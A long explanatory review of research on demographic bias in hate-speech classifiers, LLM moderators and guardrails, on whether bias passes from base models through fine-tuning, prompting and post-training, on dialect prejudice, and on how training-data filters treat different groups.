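Recent audits mostly test finished services, so they can show whether unequal errors persist but not which stage of training caused them. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues used four datasets, each half hateful and half harmless, to send more than five million queries in 2024 to Perspective and to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

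The services made very different mistakes. On long comments with explicit hate, Google's service wrongly flagged 58.4% of the harmless comments and missed 1.8% of the hateful ones, while Perspective wrongly flagged 3.3% and missed 20.9%. On the ToxiGen dataset, where the hate is more subtle, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts. Part of the difference comes from the cutoff for flagging a text, which customers can change.

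But a different cutoff would not remove the differences between groups. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of those 200. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on words that name a group, such as "black", and flagged people who were arguing against hate or using reclaimed slurs. They also missed subtle hate that used no such words, especially when it targeted LGBTQ+ people.

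Hate-speech detectors have the same problem with text written by language models. *HateBench* (2025) found that they performed unevenly across groups, and *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeated the test with newer models. On texts about gay people, Perspective flagged 87 hateful texts and 508 harmless ones, so about 85% of its flags were wrong. One of the harmless texts began, "Gay people are awesome". Nearly every other detector in the test also wrongly flagged many harmless texts about this group.

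Some developers now ask a general-purpose language model to judge posts instead of training a separate classifier. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four such models in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four had a balanced accuracy above 95% on HateCheck, a standard set of test sentences.

The comparison used 325 hateful sentence templates, each filled in turn with the names of seven groups. A group's gap is the model's error on that group minus its average error on the other six, averaged over all templates. Because only the group name changes within a template, a gap can't arise from one group having harder examples.

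Hy4 missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same hate against other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 points for GLM. For example, Hy4 missed "I really can't stand women like you" but recognised the same sentence as hateful when it named other groups. Researchers reported a similar weakness in fine-tuned BERT classifiers in 2021.

This seems to conflict with the 2025 audit, in which women received the most accurate moderation, but the two audits tested different systems, and the earlier one scored each group on different texts. The choice of texts can matter a great deal. When Wang and Song compared groups on identical harmless sentences, most of the differences in false alarms disappeared. The gaps had come largely from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

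The models also had to explain their answers. In 30 templates, Hy4 missed hate against women but caught it against another group. In 22 of those, it described the sentence about women as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual, but cited protected-group status for the other group. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the inconsistency is clear from the answers alone.

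Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the instructions. The gap for women remained, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. One model also began to miss hate against immigrants, whom the definition does not mention.

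## Does fine-tuning remove the base model's bias or pass it on?

Feng and colleagues' hate-speech classifiers made different mistakes when their base models were trained on different political text, while Sap and colleagues' classifiers picked up bias from the people who labelled the tweets. Most real classifiers have both sources of bias, and their error rates alone can't show how much each contributed. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two by changing one at a time.

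Researchers have tested the bias transfer hypothesis, which has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, stereotypes a model learns in pretraining carry over into later tasks and cause harm there. In the weak form, the base model mostly determines how much harm the finished system does. Even the weak form would be false if the base model contributed only a third of the harm. If either form were true, repairing RoBERTa once would improve most of the thousands of models that developers have built on it.

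### Two tasks and how to score them

The first task is to work out a person's job from an online biography. The dataset contains more than 400,000 biographies from Common Crawl, covering 28 occupations and each using either "he" or "she". The researchers used a version without these pronouns, but the remaining text can still indicate gender through words such as "mother".

The true-positive rate for an occupation is the share of its biographies that the classifier labels correctly. Steed and colleagues measured bias as a ratio:

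true-positive ratio = rate for "she" biographies ÷ rate for "he" biographies

If a classifier recognised 80% of the surgeons referred to as "he" and 60% of those referred to as "she", the ratio of the second rate to the first would be 0.75. Equal treatment gives a ratio of 1.

The second task is to label comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as toxic or harmless. There are almost 130,000 comments, and the researchers looked at 50 words for groups of people, such as "gay" and "Muslim". Here the bias is in the false alarms:

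false-positive ratio = false-positive rate for comments that mention the group ÷ false-positive rate for all comments

A ratio of 2 for "gay" means the classifier flags harmless comments containing the word twice as often as harmless comments in general. The paper's formula appears to swap the labels for toxic and harmless, but its text describes this ratio.

They also measured the base model's bias. For jobs, they compared the probabilities RoBERTa assigned to "she" and "he" in sentences such as "___ is a surgeon", adjusting for each pronoun's probability when the job was hidden. For groups, they had RoBERTa complete sentences that described a gay or Muslim person, then used a sentiment classifier to score how negative its 20 most likely words were.

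### Changing the base model

Steed and colleagues altered RoBERTa in three separate ways before fine-tuning it. In one version, they replaced all of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with random ones, which erased its pretraining. In another, they added random noise to the numbers that represent each word. In the third, they used SentDebias, which estimates the directions in which male and female wording differ inside the model and subtracts them.

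For the biographies, the classifiers' bias hardly changed when the base model's did, contrary to the strong form. Across the 28 occupations, the bias of the classifier without pretraining correlated at 0.93 with that of the pretrained one, although the biases of the two base models were unrelated. Pretraining raised the classifier's accuracy from 80% to 86% but barely changed the gaps between "he" and "she". SentDebias reduced RoBERTa's own bias, yet the classifier still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often in "he" biographies as in "she" biographies.

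The results for the comments were less clear. Removing the pretraining or adding noise slightly reduced the typical bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", stayed the same or grew.

### What predicts the classifier's bias?

Jobs that the unmodified RoBERTa model linked more with "she" also tended to have a higher true-positive ratio after fine-tuning. The correlation was 0.43, and a similar comparison for words that name groups gave 0.59. Steed and colleagues suspected a common cause, since web text and online biographies come from the same culture and share many associations.

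To test this, they used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. In simplified form, the equation for the biographies is

ln(true-positive ratio) = a + b × (RoBERTa's lean towards "she") + c × (share of "she" biographies)

The estimate for c was 0.633, so an occupation with 10 percentage points more "she" biographies had a ratio about 6.5% higher (a factor of e^0.0633). The estimate for b was −0.018, so reducing RoBERTa's lean by 0.3, as much as SentDebias reduced it for nurses, was associated with a rise in the ratio of only 0.5%.

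The small effect runs opposite to the hypothesis, because a weaker link between "she" and a job went with slightly better recognition of the "she" biographies. In unmodified RoBERTa, the effect ran in the expected direction but reversed when the researchers controlled for the share of "she" biographies.

The base model mattered more in detecting toxic comments. On average, a rise of 0.1 (one standard deviation) in RoBERTa's negative sentiment towards a group was associated with 3.7% more false alarms, and a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of the group's mentions that were toxic was associated with 6.3% more. But these averages include models that the researchers had damaged with noise and models fine-tuned on altered comments. For RoBERTa as released, the same calculation gives about 5.9% and 6.5%, so the base model's sentiment predicted false alarms nearly as well as the labelled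 comments did.

### Removing the bias from the labelled data

Steed and colleagues evened out the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies for each occupation in the labelled data. The classifier's bias kept almost the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.94, even though the labelled data had predicted that bias so well.

They went further with the comments, deleting every one that mentioned any of the groups. The table shows how closely each classifier's bias across all the groups matched the ordinary classifier's.

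| Correlation with the ordinary classifier's bias | All comments kept | Comments naming the groups deleted |
|---|---|---|
| With pretraining | 1 (the ordinary classifier) | 0.93 |
| Without pretraining | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The pattern disappeared only when the researchers removed both the pretraining and the comments. Without the comments, the pretrained classifier had no labelled examples of the word "gay", so its bias against the word almost certainly came from pretraining. This is good evidence that a fine-tuned model can inherit bias from its base model. A classifier can learn the same bias from either source, which suggests why changing the base model had achieved so little.

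The bottom row needs some caution, because without pretraining the toxicity classifier was only 67% accurate, compared with 94% for the ordinary one.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated these experiments on BERT and mostly agreed. But they reduced the pretrained classifier's bias for every occupation by deleting from the biographies the 75 words that BERT represented most similarly to "he" and "she". Balancing the numbers had probably failed because it left these clues to gender in the biographies.

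### Can a repair survive fine-tuning?

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had more success reducing a model's bias before the final round of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset while reducing its bias. They then discarded the part of the model that makes the final decision and fine-tuned the rest on a second dataset, without trying to reduce bias again.

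One method of reducing bias deletes a group's name from a text, measures how much the model's prediction changes, and penalises large changes. Another trains a second classifier to detect, for example, a writer's dialect from the model's internal activity, while training the main model to prevent this.

In one experiment, researchers trained hate-speech classifiers on two datasets, one from the social network Gab and the other from Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum. They then tested the classifiers on 25,000 harmless sentences from the *New York Times* that each named a group.

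| Training of the classifier | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Stormfront only | 26.9% |
| Gab, then Stormfront | 23.0% |
| Gab with bias reduction, then Stormfront | 18.8% |
| Stormfront only, with bias reduction | 16.3% |

The reduction in bias lasted through the second round of training, although about half of it came simply from the additional Gab posts. Reducing bias directly in the final task worked better. The figures are imprecise, and the first varied by about 10 points between runs.

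Other results were weaker. For tweets in African American English, false alarms fell from 21.2% to 18.8%. On a task of matching pronouns to people, the repaired model was slightly more biased than one trained directly on the task. Repairing several kinds of bias at once gave unstable results.

These findings are compatible with Steed and colleagues' results. Jin and colleagues retrained the whole model on a task close to the final one, whereas SentDebias only adjusted how the model represented words. Jin and colleagues debiased the model after pretraining, so their results don't show that cleaner web text would have the same benefit.

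### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

Many people adapt a model by writing instructions or examples into the prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged. *Bias after Prompting*, a study by researchers at Apple, uses assistants from the Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral families to test whether bias carries over in this case.

The test has 3,160 sentences, each with two occupations and a pronoun. In half of them, the pronoun could grammatically refer to either person, as in this invented example: "The mechanic phoned the receptionist because she was late." The researchers first compared the probabilities a model gave to the two occupations as the next words. They then asked the model to choose between the occupations in a multiple-choice question.

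The bias for each occupation is how often the model chose it with "he" minus how often it chose it with "she". The averages below ignore whether the bias is toward "he" or "she".

| Model | Average bias, next-word test | Average bias, multiple-choice question | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 36.9 points | 27.8 points | 0.98 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 22.0 points | 9.9 points | 0.94 |
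| Falcon, 40 billion parameters | 29.5 points | 28.2 points | 0.97 |

The correlation was at least 0.94 for every model, including Mistral. In a separate question-answering test of other traits, the lowest correlation for any model was 0.99 for socioeconomic status, 0.98 for age, 0.79 for physical appearance and 0.69 for religion, but only 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality.

The larger Llama model lost more than half of its bias and still had a correlation of 0.94. This is possible because correlation measures whether the occupations keep their relative positions, not how large the gaps are. Suppose a model's bias is +40 points for mechanics, +10 for cooks and −40 for nurses, an average size of 30. If prompting halves these to +20, +5 and −20, the average size falls to 15, but the correlation between the two sets is 1. Multiplying every bias by the same positive number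 never changes the correlation, so a high correlation doesn't show whether a prompted model is nearly fair or more biased than before.

The smaller Llama model's bias fell from 27.7 to 7.3 points on sentences where the grammar determined the answer, but rose slightly, from 46.0 to 48.7, on ambiguous sentences. The multiple-choice format helped the model read the unambiguous sentences correctly, but the model still relied on stereotypes for the ambiguous ones.

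Simple instructions made little difference. In *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, the same model's average bias was 25.8 points when the prompt asked it to promote gender equality and 32.8 points when the prompt told it to embrace misogyny. The later study used a more forceful method, stating the opposite of each stereotype, for example that all flutists are men. This reversed the pattern in the smaller Llama model (a correlation of −0.62), but in Falcon the correlation remained at 0.87.

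### Why do the results conflict?

The most important difference is probably that fine-tuning changes the model's weights and prompting does not. The two measurements in *Bias after Prompting* therefore test the same model, and it would be surprising if they disagreed completely. Fine-tuning on 400,000 biographies gives a model a lot of new evidence about which people have which jobs, and this evidence can replace what it learned before.

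Steed and colleagues also used a different kind of model, RoBERTa, a masked model with 125 million parameters, while the Apple researchers used causal models with at least 7 billion. Comparing the two studies therefore can't separate the effect of the model from that of the adaptation. But *Bias after Prompting* includes one comparison in which the weights of causal models did change, between the base versions of Mistral and Falcon and the assistants their developers made from them. Average bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 points in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. General instruction data probably contains much less about pronouns and jobs than a set of biographies does, so it would be less likely to change the models' bias.

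A third explanation is that researchers have often compared measurements that don't match. According to *Bias after Prompting*, Delobelle and colleagues (2022) attributed the conflicting findings on masked models to this problem. Steed and colleagues compared pronoun probabilities in the base model with recognition rates in the classifier, whereas the Apple researchers used one measure for both stages. Imprecise measures make a correlation look weaker than it is:

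observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the shares of the variation in each measure that come from real bias rather than noise. If the true correlation is 0.9 and half of the variation in each measure is noise, the observed correlation is 0.45. So the 0.43 that Steed and colleagues found for jobs could reflect a much stronger true correlation.

Poor measurement may also explain why SentDebias had so little effect, since the method could have hidden RoBERTa's bias from the pronoun test without removing it. But poor measurement can't explain the result for the model without pretraining. A model with random weights has no stereotypes from web text, yet the classifier built on it had nearly the same bias about jobs.

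That experiment shows what happens to the classifier if a developer changes the base model, which a correlation alone cannot show. The two biases can be correlated because one causes the other or because both have a common cause, and the Apple researchers make no causal claim. Even if a base model has the same bias as the classifier built on it, repairing the base model could achieve little because the classifier could learn the bias again from the labelled data.

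### Prejudice about dialect after post-training

Post-training also changes a model's weights, and developers use it partly to reduce bias. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether post-training removes prejudice that a model shows when race isn't mentioned.

The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard American English. For example, "they be feelin too real", in a tweet about bad dreams, becomes "they feel too real". They put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says '…' tends to be" and compared the probabilities the models gave to adjectives that could come next. Both versions mean the same thing, so any difference in the probabilities comes from the dialect. The researchers also asked the models directly about African Americans.

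GPT-4 linked African Americans most strongly with "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For speakers of African American English, its top adjectives were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text did not produce the same pattern, so the prejudice was not simply a dislike of nonstandard writing.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback, to examine the effect of post-training. An earlier version of their paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, gives the average favourability of each model's top adjectives on a scale from −2 to 2.

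| Adjectives for | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, named directly | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Speakers of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The first change is large, and the second is too small to distinguish from chance. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that filters and human raters remove open racism because people recognise it, while developers take no steps against dialect prejudice. The two models may differ in more ways than human feedback, but the contrast between the rows would be hard to explain if post-training had removed the underlying associations.

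The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models chose to convict 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in the dialect and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time when the tweet was in the dialect and 22.8% when it was in standard English. These averages include old models such as GPT-2, and the trials are artificial, so the results show the direction of the bias better than its likely size in practice.

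Newer models have the same problem. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate the same pairs of tweets on 12 traits. All three rated the dialect versions 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations less articulate. When DeepSeek rated both versions together, the gaps between its ratings grew by an average of 52% across the traits. This matters for tasks such as ranking job applicants, where a model compares people directly.

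Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often increased the bias. They present this as a contradiction of Hofmann and colleagues, but the two tests differ. Hofmann and colleagues asked models about African Americans as a group, while Kondapally and colleagues labelled a particular tweet as African American English and asked models to rate it. Post-training may have taught models to praise the group without changing how they judge its language. Fine-tuning Llama to give both versions the same score reduced the gap for about half of the traits and increased it for others.

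### Where does the dialect bias come from?

Pretraining is part of the cause. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) measured how well nine base models predicted reasoning problems written in each dialect. The average loss per token was 0.56 higher for African American English, so a typical token received about 57% of the probability it would have had in standard English. One likely reason is that the models had seen little of the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) puts the dialect's share of documents in major training corpora at between 0.007% and 0.18%.

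Preference training does not reliably correct this. It uses a reward model, a program that scores answers so that training can reinforce the better ones. Yang gave ten reward models the same problems and answers in both dialects, and eight showed a significant preference. On average, they gave higher scores to standard English for problems about algorithms and to the dialect for problems about planning, so they would not push an assistant consistently towards either. Yang trained no models, so could not establish which stage introduces the bias.

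Some models adapt to a user's dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models, and all assigned a higher probability to a standard English continuation, even after a passage in African American English. But when given a choice of continuations after such a passage, Gemma-3 picked the dialect 63.4% of the time, and Phi-4 picked it 40.1%.

### Harmless training can bring toxicity back

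Even where post-training works, later fine-tuning can accidentally undo it. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) further trained six small assistants from Google, Meta and Microsoft on Dolly. Dolly contains 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, such as summaries, and no intentionally toxic content. They used a popular method that saves computation by training only a small number of weights.

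They then gave each model 2,400 prompts, including 1,000 chosen for being severely toxic, and counted the toxic replies. Microsoft has not released base versions of its Phi models.

| Toxic replies | Base model | Developer's assistant | Assistant after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
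| Phi-3 mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Post-training made all four models with a public base version less toxic. Additional training then reversed most or all of that improvement in three of them, while Llama 2 showed no clear change after Dolly. The rates would be lower in ordinary use because many of the prompts were extreme. On 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, Gemma 2B's rate rose from 0.5% to 3.7%.

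The simplest explanation is that post-training had suppressed the toxic language without erasing it, and that fine-tuning on Dolly weakened the suppression. That can't fully explain the result for Gemma 2B, which became more toxic than its base model. The measurements come from a hate-speech classifier built on RoBERTa, which may have biases of its own.

Models that other people had fine-tuned and shared online were equally hard to predict. An "uncensored" version of Llama 2 gave toxic replies to 10% of the prompts, while a version of Gemma 2 with a similar purpose did so for only 0.8%.

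### Does the bias affect "all fine-tuned versions"?

Hugging Face's RoBERTa card warns that the model's bias will also affect its fine-tuned versions, and it uses stereotypes about jobs as an example. Steed and colleagues tested stereotypes about jobs in the same model, and their results give the warning little support. Reducing RoBERTa's bias did not make the fine-tuned classifier fairer, and a classifier without any of RoBERTa's pretraining had almost the same bias. The evidence for the warning is stronger for words such as "gay", where the bias remained even after the researchers deleted every labelled comment that contained the word. It is also stronger for assistants, whose stereotypes about jobs closely follow those of their base models.

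The card's "will affect all" is therefore too strong, and "may affect" would fit the evidence. This gives developers little reassurance, because the biography classifiers remained biased whatever the researchers did to RoBERTa. The card's warning covers only the base model, but the labelled data can be just as important, and only testing the finished system can show what bias it has.

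## Does filtering the training text solve the problem?

If developers can't rely on later training to remove a bias, they can try to keep its source out of the training text. Most already filter web text with banned-word lists, toxicity classifiers, quality classifiers or some combination. An invented sentence from a personal blog can illustrate how these methods make different mistakes: "My wife and I were the first same-sex couple to marry in our village."

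### One sentence, three filters

A blocklist removes every page that contains a listed word. C4's list includes "sex", so a program that splits words at hyphens would match "same-sex" and discard the blogger's whole page. It would have kept the page if she had written "the first two brides" instead.

A toxicity classifier scores each page, and the developer removes everything above a cutoff. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) note in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that the documentation for Perspective, one such classifier, recommends cutoffs from 0.3 to 0.9. Suppose a blog page scores 0.4 because the classifier treats mentions of gay people as a sign of abuse, as Perspective once did with "I am a gay man". The page would stay in the data with a cutoff of 0.5 but not with one of 0.3. On the C4 dataset, a cutoff of 0.5 removed 24% of the data, and 0.3 removed 39%.

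A quality classifier looks for text to keep instead of text to remove. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the one that OpenAI used for GPT-3. They trained it to tell OpenAI's preferred sources, such as Wikipedia, from random Common Crawl pages. It gives each page a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ measures how often a word or short phrase appears, wᵢ is its learned weight, and b is a constant. Phrases typical of the chosen sources have positive weights and raise the score. Among opinion articles from student newspapers, those using words such as "I" or "you" scored about 5 percentage points lower, and those twice as long scored about 9 points higher. So the blogger would probably lose points for writing "my wife and I", while a reporter describing the same wedding would not.

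### What did C4's blocklist remove?

The blocklist was originally made to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but those pages held 21% of the text. Long pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

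Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups with similar vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were mostly sexual, while others covered medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. When the researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages, most were offensive or sexual, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither. The list therefore also removed many harmless pages, including discussions of same-sex marriage.

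C4's blocklist also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. The program that identified the dialects was trained on tweets and may have misclassified slang or swearing on web pages as African American English, which would make the 42% too high. The dialect was also rare before filtering. It makes up 0.07% of the pages in C4, and restoring everything the blocklist removed would raise that to only about 0.11%.

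FineWeb and Dolma 3 avoid most of these mistakes because their banned-word lists apply only to page addresses.

### Who writes "high-quality" text?

Gururangan and colleagues applied their rebuilt classifier to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers, and matched 968 of the schools with official statistics about their areas. Articles from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. With the other factors held constant, a school in an entirely rural county scored 6.9 percentage points lower than one in an entirely urban county. Scores were 1 point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher.

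These effects are modest, and together the factors account for only 14% of the variation between schools. The subject of an article mattered much more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. The study did not measure how many articles a developer would discard, which depends on the score chosen as the cutoff.

The classifier measures how closely text resembles the sources OpenAI chose, which is a poor guide to quality in other senses. It gave similar scores to news from reliable and unreliable outlets, and it rated Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction.

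### Do newer filters treat groups equally?

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems on sentences from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. Four are filters for training text: C4's blocklist, a list of slurs from Hatebase, the toxicity classifier from Dolma, and HateBERT, a version of BERT further trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The other three are guardrails, which check an assistant's prompts and answers and block any they classify as unsafe. They are Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which researchers released with a safety benchmark.

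The researchers used software to find mentions of gender and regional origin in 102,727 English documents. They then compared how often each filter flagged different groups, using the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged.

| Share of mentions flagged | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
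| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

C4's blocklist and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people, whose gender matches their sex at birth. They also flagged mentions of women 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as mentions of men. The other three filters show no such pattern, so most of the evidence of unequal treatment concerns guardrails rather than training-text filters.

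The table doesn't show how likely a filter is to remove an ordinary sentence about a transgender person, because the sample leaves out every sentence that passed all four filters. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 sentences about transgender people and 10,000 about cisgender people. The filters flag 100 sentences in the first group, including 77 flagged by the blocklist, and 200 in the second, including 97 flagged by the blocklist. Among flagged sentences, the blocklist's rates are 77% and 48.5%, much like those in the table. Across the whole corpus, the blocklist flags 0.77% of the sentences about transgender people and 0.97% of those about cisgender people, which reverses the difference.

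The guardrails don't decide which sentences enter the sample, but their results are correlated with the blocklist's. Stranisci and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of 0.25 between the blocklist and Llama Guard, and 0.50 between the blocklist and each of the other two guardrails, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If more of the transgender sentences entered the sample because they contained sexual words, the guardrails would probably flag more of them for the same reason. The comparison also doesn't separate pornography from harmless sentences.

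The table is also inconsistent. If each sentence triggered at least one filter, the four filters' rates for any group should add up to at least 100%, but the rates for cisgender people add up to 77%. The researchers may have used different cutoffs to select the sentences and to count the flags.

The largest gap in the audit is for Central America. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning the region, compared with 26.2% for all other regions, and the blocklist flagged 99.3%. Such uniform results might come from a few websites repeating the same advertisement, in which case we could learn little from them about how these systems treat Central Americans in general. Some other samples are very small. The rates for Eastern Europe are consistent with a sample of 63 sentences, and those for gender-nonconforming people with a sample of 55.

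Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that guardrails flagged. For example, Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about scraping a wart to examine it, but one student wanted to keep the sentence as health information.

Stranisci and colleagues chose extra sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and those are probably harder to judge than most, so the percentages above are not error rates for normal use. The students agreed on 85% of the sentences, but both kept so many that chance alone would produce about 72% agreement. Their reasons could also conflict. They wanted to remove some advertisements for sex workers as degrading, but keep others so that sex workers would still appear in the training text.

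The filters also let harmful text through. Of the 257,210 sentences that no filter flagged, the guardrails judged between 1.5% and 4.2% unsafe. Many of the sentences Llama Guard judged unsafe involved privacy or copyright, which the filters were not meant to detect. But MD-Judge classed 2,948 of the sentences as toxic or unfair to a group, which three of the four filters are meant to detect.

### What does a filtered model lose?

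To measure how filtering affects a model, Longpre and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter causal models from scratch on different versions of the Pile and of C4 without its blocklist. They then fine-tuned every model on the same tasks. Models trained on toxicity-filtered text wrote less toxic text, but were also worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions on unrelated subjects.

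| Text removed from C4 | Data left | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic pages | 92% | +1.7% |
| Lowest-quality pages, lenient cutoff | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest-quality pages, strict cutoff | 46% | +0.7% |

A smaller corpus can't fully explain the losses, since scores rose slightly even when the strict quality filter removed more than half of C4. Removing the least toxic pages produced the models that were best at recognising toxicity on every dataset. This fits Goldberg's argument that a model has to be trained on abusive text to recognise abuse.

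Quality filtering made the models' text more toxic. Longpre and colleagues could not fully explain this, but they found that quality and toxicity scores are poorly aligned. Books score well on quality, yet they contain more profanity and sexual content than any other part of the Pile. Removing books, 7% of the Pile, reduced toxic output by 6.2%. Removing social-media text raised it by 0.4%, but that text was just 1.2% of the corpus, so this result is weak evidence about models trained on a lot of it. The books result does show that professionally edited text can be a source of toxic language.

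Longpre and colleagues trained only one model on each version of the corpus, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also used Perspective both to filter the text and to judge the output. A filtered model might avoid the words that Perspective recognises while still expressing abuse in other ways.

Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) give further evidence in *HateBERT* that training on toxic text helps models detect it. They trained BERT further on about 1.5 million messages from Reddit communities banned for abusive content, though only 17% of the messages contained a word from a list of offensive terms. They then fine-tuned the resulting model, HateBERT, and ordinary BERT on three sets of labelled tweets and compared their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

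| Type of language to detect | BERT | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 80.3 | 80.9 |
| Abusive | 72.7 | 76.5 |
| Hateful towards women or migrants | 48.0 | 51.6 |

The first gain is no larger than the variation between runs, but the other two are clear. Caselli and colleagues did not train a version on ordinary Reddit posts for comparison, so those gains may come partly from exposure to informal writing. HateBERT also did worse than BERT on the other two sets after fine-tuning on the tweets about women and migrants.

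HateBERT's language became much more abusive. BERT's top three completions of "Women are ___" were "excluded", "encouraged" and "included", while HateBERT's were all insults. This makes HateBERT a poor choice for writing text, but it matters little in a classifier that only outputs a label, provided the labels are fair.

### Can toxic text make a model easier to control?

Longpre and colleagues measured their models' toxicity before anyone tried to suppress it, whereas *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens afterwards. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) had found that preference training made GPT-2 less toxic without removing what it had learned in pretraining. From this, Li and colleagues reasoned that if toxic knowledge survives, a model that represents toxicity more distinctly might be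 easier to correct.

Researchers often treat a concept as a direction in the space of a model's internal activity. A model with more concepts than dimensions has to let some directions overlap, so pushing its activity away from one concept disturbs others. Li and colleagues defined the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over every j other than i

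Each v is a direction of length 1, so E is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. With N concepts in M dimensions, the highest entanglement is at least

√[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)]

In a test on a tiny model with 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, a concept with few examples was more entangled than the others. Adding examples reduced its entanglement to about the average of 0.8. The minimum possible in this model is √(8/44), or about 0.43.

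In the main experiment, researchers trained Olmo-1B, a small causal model from Ai2, on C4 plus posts from 4chan. They varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five points and trained each version twice. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so every version had the same amount of clean text. C4 is only relatively clean, since Mendu and colleagues classed 2.1% of its pages as toxic.

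More 4chan text generally made the base model more toxic, but also better at detecting toxicity. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from the activity of the model's attention heads, which combine information from different words. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average for the version with 25% 4chan text than for the clean one, and the 25% version had more heads that gave especially high accuracy.

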